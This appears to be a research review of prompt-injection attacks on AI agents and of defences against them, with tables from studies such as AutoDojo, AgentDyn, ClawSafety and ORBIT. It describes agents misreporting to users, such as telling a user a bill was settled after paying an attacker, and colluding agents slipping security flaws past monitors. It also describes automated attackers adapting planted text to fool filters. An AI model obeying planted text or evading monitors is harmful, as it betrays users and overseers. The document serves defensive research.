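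In scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human contestants had. It also succeeded against a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live system even when the attacker has only partial information about that system.

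OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded less than 4% of the time. After correcting one scoring error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack replayed from the competition. As in the Google DeepMind study, the protections outside the model were off.

GPT-5.6 did less well on harder material that OpenAI had kept out of training, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some unfamiliar sets of tasks and all agentic coding. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that no model could reach 100% on every test. Even so, the range suggests that resistance learned in some kinds of agent only partly carries over to others.

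Nasr and colleagues noted that training gave image classifiers real robustness only when it included attacks optimised during training, and then only against similar attacks. GPT-Red applies this idea to agents on a much larger scale, and the same limit may apply. Nasr and colleagues also warned developers against treating success against any particular automated attacker as the goal. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested against GPT-Red, so its score of less than 4% may partly reflect training against that one attacker. Google DeepMind's attacker would provide a more independent test, but neither company has published results against the other's models.

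## What adaptive tests have found about defences outside the model

Researchers have rarely tested the strongest automated attackers against defences outside the model. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests, and Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's outer protections in their main experiments. Other studies from 2026 tested such defences with weaker attackers and found that they mostly resisted attacks much better than filters did, but several stopped agents from finishing legitimate work. Rules about which tools an agent may use did little to stop attackers who altered the user's own task.

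### AutoDojo

The broadest of these studies is AutoDojo (Ma and colleagues, June 2026). It tested ten defences on three of AgentDojo's suites with five main agent models, and nine of the ten on AgentDyn's three suites with two models. It excluded AgentDojo's Workspace suite because agents in early trials completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of that suite's cases. That left 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo.

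The attacker controls a passage in something the agent will read, such as a bill, but cannot change the text around it. The attacker does not know the user's request or which defence is running. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the passage, then receives a count of the user tasks involving the bill in which the attacker's goal was achieved. It uses that count to write a better passage, and has six rounds for each goal.

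The table gives percentages for AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's usual template, and the last column covers runs without an attack.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Reminder | Prompting | 39.3 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 51.7 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
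| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| Progent | Outside the model | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| DRIFT | Outside the model, with a model as judge | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| CaMeL | Outside the model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| ROPE | Outside the model | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |

PIGuard had no recorded failures against the fixed attack but failed in more than a quarter of cases against the adaptive one. Adapting the attack did not make it more successful against Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. Some adaptive figures are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues did not let the adaptive attacker reuse an existing attack text. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer estimate.

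GPT-4o-mini is an old model that is easy to fool, and the defences differ less on newer models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 1.8% of cases even without a defence, so tests on that model provide little evidence about any of the defences. Across the other three main models, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard in 5% to 11% of cases. It beat Progent, ROPE and CaMeL in fewer than 8% of cases on every model, and CaMeL in no more than 1.8%.

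All of CaMeL's failures were in the Travel suite, where the fixed attack did about as well as the adaptive one. Some of these failures may come from a text-only attack that gets the agent to recommend a hotel, which CaMeL was not designed to stop. In Banking, no attack on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded against CaMeL or ROPE, both of which check where an account number came from.

### How hard the attacker tried

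Giving the attacker twelve rounds instead of six raised its success against PIGuard only slightly, from 28.0% to 30.8%. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two DeepSeek models lowered it by a few points. Better feedback had mixed effects. When the attacker learned the outcome for each user task separately, its success in Travel rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. When it also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its overall success fell to 23.4%. Ma and colleagues explain that the attacker then concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote passages that were worse at steering the agent. Microsoft's email contest showed a similar trade-off.

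Ma and colleagues tried these variations only against PIGuard, so their results don't show how well AutoDojo would do against Progent or ROPE with a bigger budget. They also compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, and at least one of those did better against DRIFT.

The figures for Progent and DRIFT probably understate the risk for another reason. Both defences call a language model while the agent works. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their attacks against versions of the defences that called a cheap open model, then measured success against versions that called GPT-4o. Attacks developed directly against the GPT-4o versions might succeed more often.

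### Why the learned parts are softer

DRIFT was the only defence outside the model that clearly did worse against the adaptive attack. The attack's success rate more than doubled on all five models, for example from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The counts are small. Successful attacks rose from about 10 to 25 out of 389 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 1 to 6 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

DRIFT uses a language model to remove instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a model also runs a check when the agent departs from its plan. Ma and colleagues argue that such components work like filters, in that an attacker can keep rewording a passage until the model misjudges it.

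The danger arises when a language model reads untrusted text and the system then accepts the model's judgement as permission. DRIFT does this, and so does Progent when its policy model widens the rules after reading a tool result. Fooling CaMeL's quarantined model, by contrast, does not give the attacker permission for anything, because the model's output stays untrusted. The adaptive attack did slightly better than the fixed one against Progent on three of the five models. These differences amount to a few cases in single runs, so the reasoning supports this explanation more strongly than the statistics do.

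Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found a starker contrast in a simpler setting, a chatbot with no tools. They hid three secrets in the chatbot's instructions and gave an automated attacker up to 500 rounds of ten attempts. Every defence that relied on a model had a serious leak within 300 rounds. A hard-coded rule that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attempts. However, the test, like the rule, detected leaks by searching for exact text, so both could have missed a disguised secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells software for checking such defences.

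### How much the user leaves open

Attack success also depends on what the user asks for. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three levels according to how much they leave to the text the agent reads:

- A fully specified request gives the action and all its details. The user might ask the agent to pay 80 euros to an account number typed into the request.
- A request with open parameters, like the bill errand, gives the action but leaves out some details.
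- An action-open request leaves even the action to the text, as when the user asks the agent to read a letter and do what it says.

The table gives the percentage of adaptive attacks that succeeded at each level, again on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 60.5 | 79.2 |
| PIGuard | 17.3 | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| ProtectAI | 3.9 | 18.5 | 45.8 |
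| DataFilter | 20.5 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Progent | 3.1 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| DRIFT | 3.9 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | 3.1 | 4.6 | 8.3 |

When the user has told the agent to take details or instructions from a document, an attacker's passage can look like the rest of the document. Ma and colleagues traced one run of the bill-paying task with the PIGuard filter in place. PIGuard removed the fixed attack from the bill, but it left the adapted bill unchanged because no sentence in it read as an instruction. The agent then paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

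Progent and DRIFT show this pattern on AgentDyn, although Ma and colleagues conclude that both defences, along with ROPE, escape it. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks beat DRIFT in 14.0% of AgentDyn's 114 action-open cases and 1.8% of its fully specified ones. The figures for Progent were 15.8% and 7.9%. ROPE stayed below 4% at every level. AgentDojo provides weaker evidence because its four action-open tasks give only 24 attack cases, so one case moves the attack success rate by about four points. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent failed in 5 of the 24.

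The level made little difference in AgentDyn's Daily Life suite, where attacks on an undefended agent succeeded more than 66% of the time at every level. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the agent goes through similar steps there whatever the user asks, and so reads similar amounts of hostile text. They also sorted the tasks by hand and acknowledge that some of their choices are debatable.

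### Protection by blocking work

On many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT allow the agent to use only tools that read data. Unless the defence later relaxes its rules, the agent then cannot make a payment, whether the request comes from an attacker or an honest letter. Blocking all payments in this way counts as a success for the defence when measured by attack success rate.

In AutoDojo, attacks succeeded least often against CaMeL, but CaMeL also usually reduced task completion the most. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 15 of 57 tasks with CaMeL and 38 with no defence. Across the five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini, 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, but slightly raised it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points on the three models that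 Ma and colleagues focus on.

Filters can reduce task performance just as much. PIGuard lowered it by 23 points with GPT-4o-mini and 44 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash because it also deletes ordinary text that the agent needs. Progent and ROPE were safer than PIGuard on AgentDojo's tasks and reduced performance less.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo may overstate the effectiveness of defences that rely on a plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Paying a bill is their example of a task that doesn't, because the request is enough to predict that the agent will read a file and then send money.

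AgentDyn's tasks involve shopping, software projects and daily life. Each one requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction written by someone other than the user, such as a shop's checkout page asking the customer to log in first. The tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three or four in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools to choose from. The table shows the percentages for the fixed attack.

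| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks succeed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 1.1 |

CaMeL's agent completed none of the tasks because it writes its whole program before reading anything, and every task depends on what the agent reads. The zero in the attack column is therefore no evidence of security. It is also unsurprising, since Li and colleagues chose tasks with a property that CaMeL cannot handle. The result matters to people whose agents do this kind of work, but it is little evidence of how often people need it.

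Progent, by contrast, failed because its policy model often set the wrong permissions when more tools were available. These mistakes accumulated until they blocked nearly all the useful tools. DRIFT can revise its plan but still depends heavily on its initial plan.

Li and colleagues' test set-up may have made the defences look worse than they would in use. Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish without asking. A real user could have approved some of the steps, but would have been interrupted more often.

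A defence can block most useful work and still let attacks through. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed only 1 of the 20 Daily Life tasks, yet 31% of the fixed attacks in that suite succeeded. Progent had removed permissions that the tasks needed and left in place those that the attacks used.

Li and colleagues suggest that training models to resist attacks may be more practical than these defences. They cite Meta SecAlign, which completed 55% of the tasks while 9% of attacks succeeded. But they tested it with the fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack nearly always succeeded against the same model.

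On AgentDyn, ROPE has the best combination of task completion and resistance to attack. In AutoDojo's tests with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced task completion from 46.7% to 43.3%, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. These results need independent checking because the teams behind AutoDojo, AgentDyn, ROPE, DRIFT and PIGuard overlap, although the researchers' publication of poor results for PIGuard and DRIFT makes them more credible. Even with the fixed attack, AutoDojo reports a success rate against ROPE on AgentDyn several times higher than ROPE's own paper does. A different choice of router might explain this.

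### Progent on a small open model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who did not build Progent, tested the defence on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both served as the agent and generated Progent's policies. Progent's designers had reported that adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o.

The replication's adaptive attack targeted Progent's learned part, a policy model that the configuration allowed to widen the agent's permissions. The attack was designed to make this model permit the harmful action. The table gives average attack success over three runs, in percent.

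| Suite | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent reduced attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one overall. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of user tasks, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. In Workspace, where no attack had succeeded even without a defence, completion fell from 56% to 29%.

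The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the harmful action as routine, to get it past the policy model, also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They used a single attack template and did not refine it with an automated attacker.

Narisetty and colleagues also used a small sample, only the first eight user tasks in each suite, so the rise in Banking from 1.9% to 3.7% is about one extra case per run. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with almost no randomness, so their agreement does not show that other tasks would give similar results. Qwen2.5-7B is also a weak agent that often fails to carry out an attack because it lacks the ability. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have an interest in the result.

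AutoDojo supports the same conclusion with a better attacker and more models. Filters fail against modest adaptive attacks, but the two studies make it unlikely that Progent does. Neither study tried attacks that used only actions the policy already allowed, which Narisetty and colleagues name as the obvious next test.

### Changing the task instead of adding one

A benchmark from Amazon contains attacks of roughly that kind. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) study what they call task tampering, in which the attacker changes the result of the task the user requested. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the order record determines the refund. The record supports a refund of about $900, but the buyer's evidence gives a higher figure. The attack succeeds if the agent pays the higher figure.

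Zhang and colleagues count text as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. By this definition, whether the altered bill is an attack depends on the user's instructions. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill as written, the bill has authority over the account number, so a false number is misinformation rather than an attack. A different number in the bill is an attack if the user asks the agent to take the account number from last month's payment.

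The benchmark has 90 cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote several attacks with the same harmful result. Some are the usual planted instructions, which tell the agent what to do. Others use false claims about, for example, the rules, the available options or the current facts. The table shows percentages averaged over five models.

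| Defence | All attacks succeed | Attacks that state a goal | Attacks that misstate the facts | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| DRIFT, text removal only | 6.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| DRIFT, complete | 7.0 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 88.9 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 12.4 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

A check on permitted tools can do almost nothing about these attacks. An agent that settles disputes needs permission to issue refunds, and an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. Progent's overall result was statistically indistinguishable from having no defence, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it. When Zhang and colleagues examined individual tool calls for two of the models, they found that Progent and the complete version of DRIFT blocked only 11 of 173 harmful calls. All 11 blocks came from checks on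 a call's arguments rather than on which tool it used.

Checks on arguments could help more with the right rules. Capping the refund at the amount in the order record would stop the example attack. But that amount is unknown until the agent reads the record, so the rule has to specify which source the limit may come from. Progent's automatically written policies rarely specified this.

Most of DRIFT's protection came from the model that removes suspicious text, which is the part an adaptive attacker can target. That model worked well against attacks that stated a goal but much less well against false statements of fact. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some attacks to evade a similar detector but did not adapt them to DRIFT itself, so the 6.6% figure may be optimistic.

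CaMeL did best because Zhang and colleagues wrote policies for it that required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. But its agent completed only 13.3% of tasks, so it had few chances to make a wrong refund decision. The 1.3% therefore reflects both real protection and unfinished tasks, and the averages don't show how much each contributed.

A prompt that explained which sources outrank others in each setting did surprisingly well, lowering attack success to 8.9%. When not under attack, agents completed 99.3% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues caution that the prompt contains the principles they used to design the test cases, so it may work less well elsewhere. The prompt also leaves the decision to the model, which an adaptive attacker could exploit.

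They recommend that future defences accept each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. ROPE comes close to this, but they did not test it. Such a check would still miss the harm in 38 of the 90 cases, where it lies in text that the agent writes, such as a false statement in an email to a customer. A list of trusted sources cannot supply the correct wording for that text.

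## Comparing agent architectures with the model held fixed

Most of the tests described so far changed the defence or the attacker and kept the agent the same. To learn whether a result depends on the agent's architecture, researchers have to change the architecture and keep everything else the same. Several studies have tried this since late 2025, but hardly any of them also compared results with and without a defence. Many tested whether agents refuse harmful requests from their own users, which is a different problem from resisting planted instructions.

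### Four cells

The smallest adequate experiment tests two architectures, such as a single agent and a coordinating agent that hands out work to specialists, each with and without the defence. The model, tasks and tools stay the same in all four conditions. Comparing the two undefended conditions shows how much the architecture matters by itself. Comparing the defence's effect in each architecture shows whether it generalises across them.

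The attacker is the hardest part to hold fixed. If a researcher writes attacks against one architecture and replays them on another, the second will probably look safer than it is. A fair test gives the attacker the same knowledge and number of attempts against every configuration, and lets the attack adapt to each one separately. It also needs a utility score for each configuration.

### A worked example with invented numbers

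Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 4% in architecture A and from 10% to 4% in architecture B. Let *p*₀ be the rate without the defence and *p*₁ the rate with it.

| Invented figures | Architecture A | Architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence off, *p*₀ | 40% | 10% |
| Defence on, *p*₁ | 4% | 4% |
| Absolute reduction, *p*₀ − *p*₁ | 36 points | 6 points |
| Relative reduction, 1 − *p*₁/*p*₀ | 90% | 60% |
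| Remaining risk, *p*₁ | 4% | 4% |

The defence's absolute reduction in risk is six times as large in A, its relative reduction is 1.5 times as large, and the remaining risk is the same in both architectures. Someone deciding whether the defence is worth the loss of utility needs the absolute reduction, while someone choosing between two defended agents needs the remaining risk.

None of the three shows whether the defence generalises. If the defence stopped the same share of attacks in B as in A, 1% would succeed in B, not 4%. One explanation is that the same four attacks in every hundred succeed in both architectures because the defence can't stop them in either, and B already stopped many of the others without the defence. In that case, the defence works equally well in both. Another is that the four that succeed in B are attacks that the defence stops in A, perhaps because B has a tool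 that the monitor doesn't cover. The percentages are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to compare results attack by attack.

With 100 test cases per cell, four successes are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 10%, so the two remaining risks may not be equal. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, decides in advance that a difference of under two percentage points is negligible, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger.

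### Planted content in different harnesses

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted hostile content in the skill files, emails and web pages that a personal assistant reads. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Changing the model made a bigger difference. Within OpenClaw, the success rate ranged from 40.0% with Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% with GPT-5.1.

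The NemoClaw figure is surprising because NemoClaw's sandbox and network filter made OpenClaw safer in the tests by Pirch and colleagues. The results may differ because of what counts as a successful attack. Some ClawSafety attacks succeed when a false value ends up in a document the user asked for, which a sandbox isn't designed to block. The gap may also be due to sampling. ClawSafety has 120 cases, but the percentages for NemoClaw and Nanobot only fit a set of 72, so the three harnesses may not have been tested on the same mix of cases.

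The best harness can depend on the model. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested four models in two harnesses against attacks meant to leave a lasting instruction in the agent's own files, such as its memory. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five kinds of file with 30 cases each.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 57 |
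| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 78 |

Nanobot would appear to be the safer harness if only GPT-5.4 were tested, and the less safe one if only Gemini 3.1 Pro were. The differences for the other two models are small enough to be due to chance.

*SkillHarm* (2026) found a similar reversal with malicious skills for coding agents. Attacks on GPT-5.4 were less successful in the OpenCode harness than in OpenAI's Codex, but one of the two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4.7 was much more successful in OpenCode than in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 4.7 was still harder to attack than GPT-5.4 when both ran in OpenCode, so Claude Code's good results came partly from the model and partly from the harness.

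### AgentFence

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison with a fixed model. It runs Qwen2.5-32B in eight agent frameworks on 91 research questions. Each attack builds up over many turns of a conversation. The attacker can use any channel meant for outside information, including the user's prompt, retrieved documents, tool results, shared memory and messages between agents. A run counts as a security break if, for example, the agent uses a tool it has no permission for, obeys a source with no authority, or lets the attacker alter its goal.

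The break rate, averaged over the attack classes that apply to each framework, ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. The fourteen classes have little in common. Attacks that run up the user's costs had the highest break rate, at 0.62 across frameworks, and misleading passages in retrieved documents reached 0.47. The two classes that Puppala and colleagues call direct and indirect prompt injection both stayed below 0.20. A framework's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists planted instructions.

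Some of the numbers also conflict. Puppala and colleagues mark a framework as exposed to an attack class if those attacks succeed in at least 30% of runs. They mark all eight frameworks as exposed to direct prompt injection, which cannot be right if the average success rate for that class is below 20%.

AgentFence's experiments with individual settings may be more useful than its ranking. Switching off persistent memory in two of the agents reduced breaks from misleading documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Loosening one setting at a time, such as the number of retries or the range of tools, raised the break rate from 0.18 to 0.46 for delegation attacks and from 0.58 to 0.81 for cost attacks. Both increases are larger than the 0.22 gap between the average break rates of the best and worst frameworks. AgentFence leaves each framework's built-in tools and retries in place, so part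 of the ranking may come from settings that a developer could change in a few minutes. It did not test any defence.

### When the user is the attacker

In the bill errand, the user is honest and the attacker is a stranger. Much of the research on architecture instead studies misuse, in which the user asks for something harmful and a safe agent refuses. Systems like CaMeL trust the user's request, so they would offer little protection in tests of misuse.

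Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, compared a single agent with five multi-agent systems, all using GPT-4o. In a centralised system, a coordinating agent plans the work and assigns it to others, while in a decentralised one the agents pass work among themselves. Three of the four benchmarks consist of requests for dangerous code (RedCode), harmful actions on websites (SafeArena) and harmful use of tools (AgentHarm). The fourth, ASB, adds a malicious instruction to the user's prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each system fully completed.

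| System | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5 | 81.5 | 46.0 | 57.3 |
| Centralised, Magentic-One | 83.7 | 92.5 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| Centralised, LangGraph | 52.8 | 75.6 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| Centralised, OpenAI Agents | 69.8 | 70.7 | not reported | 20.5 |
| Decentralised, Swarm | 73.0 | 99.0 | 15.9 | 65.9 |
| Decentralised, LangGraph | 24.5 | 84.0 | 17.6 | 27.6 |

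The family an architecture belongs to predicts very little. On RedCode, the two decentralised systems differ by 48 points and the three centralised ones by 31. (The AgentHarm figure for OpenAI Agents is doubtful, because the outcomes in that row add up to 113%.)

Arora and colleagues also recorded which part of each system refused. On AgentHarm, LangGraph's planner stopped 79% of the requests. Magentic-One's planner stopped only 3%, partly because the system had no instruction to halt when its planner refused. The agents further down stopped another 52%. With Qwen3-30B in place of GPT-4o, refusals by LangGraph's planner fell to 43%, while refusals by its other agents rose from 5% to 38%. A safety check that works at the planning stage with one model may therefore be in the wrong place for another.

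The frameworks in that study differ in many ways. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 configurations built in one framework, changing roughly one feature at a time. It sorts each run by whether the system refused while planning, refused later, did something harmful without finishing the task, or completed the harmful task.

In browser tasks with GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful requests. Adding a coordinator that delegated to one general-purpose agent lowered this to 3–5%. Dividing the work among two to four specialists raised it to 27–38%, and slightly improved performance on legitimate tasks. With two specialists, refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40%. Each specialist received only the coordinator's instruction for its own step, so it could not tell what the whole task was for.

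The arrangement of the agents also mattered, but its effect depended on the task. In a star, a coordinator directs the specialists. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed. Each multi-agent arrangement had four specialists.

| Arrangement | Browser | Writing code | Desktop |
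|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the worst arrangement for browsing but the best multi-agent arrangement for the other two kinds of work. The desktop figures are less reliable because they come from only 44 tasks, so the results range only from two to seven completed requests.

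These results may not carry over to indirect prompt injection, and some could reverse. Hiding the overall task from a specialist makes it less likely to refuse a malicious user, but the dual-model pattern relies on the same kind of isolation to protect an honest user. Hagag and colleagues say that indirect prompt injection may interact differently with architecture, but they did not test it or any defence.

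### Switching defences on and off

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later testing framework by an overlapping team, comes closer to the four-cell experiment. It lets researchers vary the attack, the defence and the arrangement of agents separately. With no defence, Qwen3-235B completed 17% of harmful browser requests as a single agent, 22% in a mesh and 36% in a star. The 19-point rise from single agent to star has a 95% interval of 7 to 31 points, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

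The researchers then added four defences to the star, one at a time: a safety message in the system prompt, a model that judges each action separately, a similar model that also takes earlier actions into account, and a dual-model design. Each reduced Qwen's rate from 36% to between 7% and 10%. However, they did not test the defences on the single agent, which started at 17%, so we can't tell whether the defences would have cut its rate by the same proportion or to the same 7% to 10%. The scoring model also changed, from GPT-4o for the undefended runs to GPT-4.1 for the defended ones.

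ORBIT's clearest result comes from changing the attack. Several GPT-5.4 agents, arranged in a star topology, fixed bugs in a shared software project. In one test, a single compromised agent secretly tried to add a security flaw, and in the other, two agents colluded to add one. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
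|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 30 |
| Safety message | 64 | 40 |
| Monitor of single actions | 12 | 30 |
| Guardian with memory | 12 | 34 |
| Dual-model design | 48 | 24 |

The monitor cut the compromised agent's success by 60 points but made no difference to collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look innocent on their own. The safety message had worked as well as any other defence against harmful browser requests, but it did almost nothing against the compromised agent. A defence can therefore fail to generalise even when the model and the architecture stay the same. The dual-model design also reduced the share of bugs the agents fixed by about nine points when there was no attack.

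In one part, ORBIT tested three arrangements of agents with and without every defence. Colluding agents tried to get more than their fair share when a group divided up software tasks. Even without a defence, they gained no consistent advantage for the defences to remove. None of ORBIT's published results cover planted instructions, although the framework supports them.

*SAIGuard* (2026) reports a complete comparison that includes prompt injection. It tests a defence for groups of agents in four arrangements, and compares it with three other defences and with no defence. SAIGuard had the lowest or nearly the lowest attack success rate in all four arrangements. The design is right and the result is encouraging, but the defence's developers ran the test. The arrangements also differ only in which agents exchange messages, so the test leaves out most of the differences between, say, a browser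 agent and a coding agent.

### When the model matters more

A strong enough model can make the architecture look almost irrelevant. The next table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that agents completed in the browser tests from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*.

| Model | Single agent | Two specialists | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 | 0 |
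| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 38 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 | 36 |

Changing the arrangement shifts GPT-5.4's results by one point and Qwen3-VL's by 31. In ORBIT's browser tests, the choice of model was the largest single factor, with results for single agents ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27% for Llama 70B. The model also mattered more than the harness for planted instructions in ClawSafety, where results differed by 35 points between models and 9 between harnesses. Results for AutoDojo's undefended agents varied even more between models. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

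These results don't show that architecture stops mattering once models are good. The strong models' rates were already close to zero, so an architecture could barely lower them, and any increase it caused would be hard to detect in 100 cases. The attacks were also fixed, not adaptive. GPT-4o's rate in the browser tests varied from 3% to 38% depending on the configuration, a wider range than the 0% to 27% across all six models working alone.

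Averaging over models can hide effects like these. Gringras ran about 60,000 evaluations of six models, called directly and through three kinds of harness. The tests measured bias, truthfulness and similar qualities, not resistance to attacks. On average, two of the harnesses changed the scores by less than one point. The third splits a question among several workers. On the same questions, it increased Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear by 17 points and reduced Llama 4's by 19.

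### What else changes with the architecture

A harness comes with its own prompts, tools, limits and default behaviours, so an experiment that swaps harnesses usually changes all of these. Gringras therefore attributes each result to the whole harness. For example, the harness that splits up questions often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them to the workers, so part of its apparent effect on safety came from changing the test.

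Prompts alone could produce many of the differences in this section. In ORBIT, adding one safety message to the system prompt lowered Qwen's rate in the star by 29 points, which is more than the 19-point gap between the star and a single agent. If two frameworks come with different default prompts, a comparison between them may mostly measure the effect of the prompts. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* reduces this problem by keeping safety instructions out of every prompt, but its specialists still have fewer tools than its single agent and are prompted differently.

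Limits on turns and retries are also hard to equalise. *EVOMAL* (2026) replayed the same attack in several coding harnesses with identical tasks and sandbox, but had to raise the turn limit in one harness so that one of its models could finish. The limit can affect the result because harm often builds up over a run. *AgentHazard* (2026) ran one Qwen model in three harnesses and found that the rate of harmful behaviour roughly tripled between the first and third rounds in two of them, but the pattern differed in Claude Code. The harnesses could therefore rank differently after one round than after three.

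Errors in judging also affect these comparisons. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) gave the same 65 harmful prompts to two frameworks. AutoGen refused 52% of them and CrewAI refused 31%. But some models that appeared to comply had invented the output without running anything, so a failure to refuse did not always mean that harm occurred. When Gringras rescored his data with a simple keyword test for refusals, four of five exploratory findings changed, and some reversed. ORBIT's judge agreed with a person on 91 of 100 runs, which is accurate enough to detect a drop from 72% to 12% but not to distinguish 7% from 10%.

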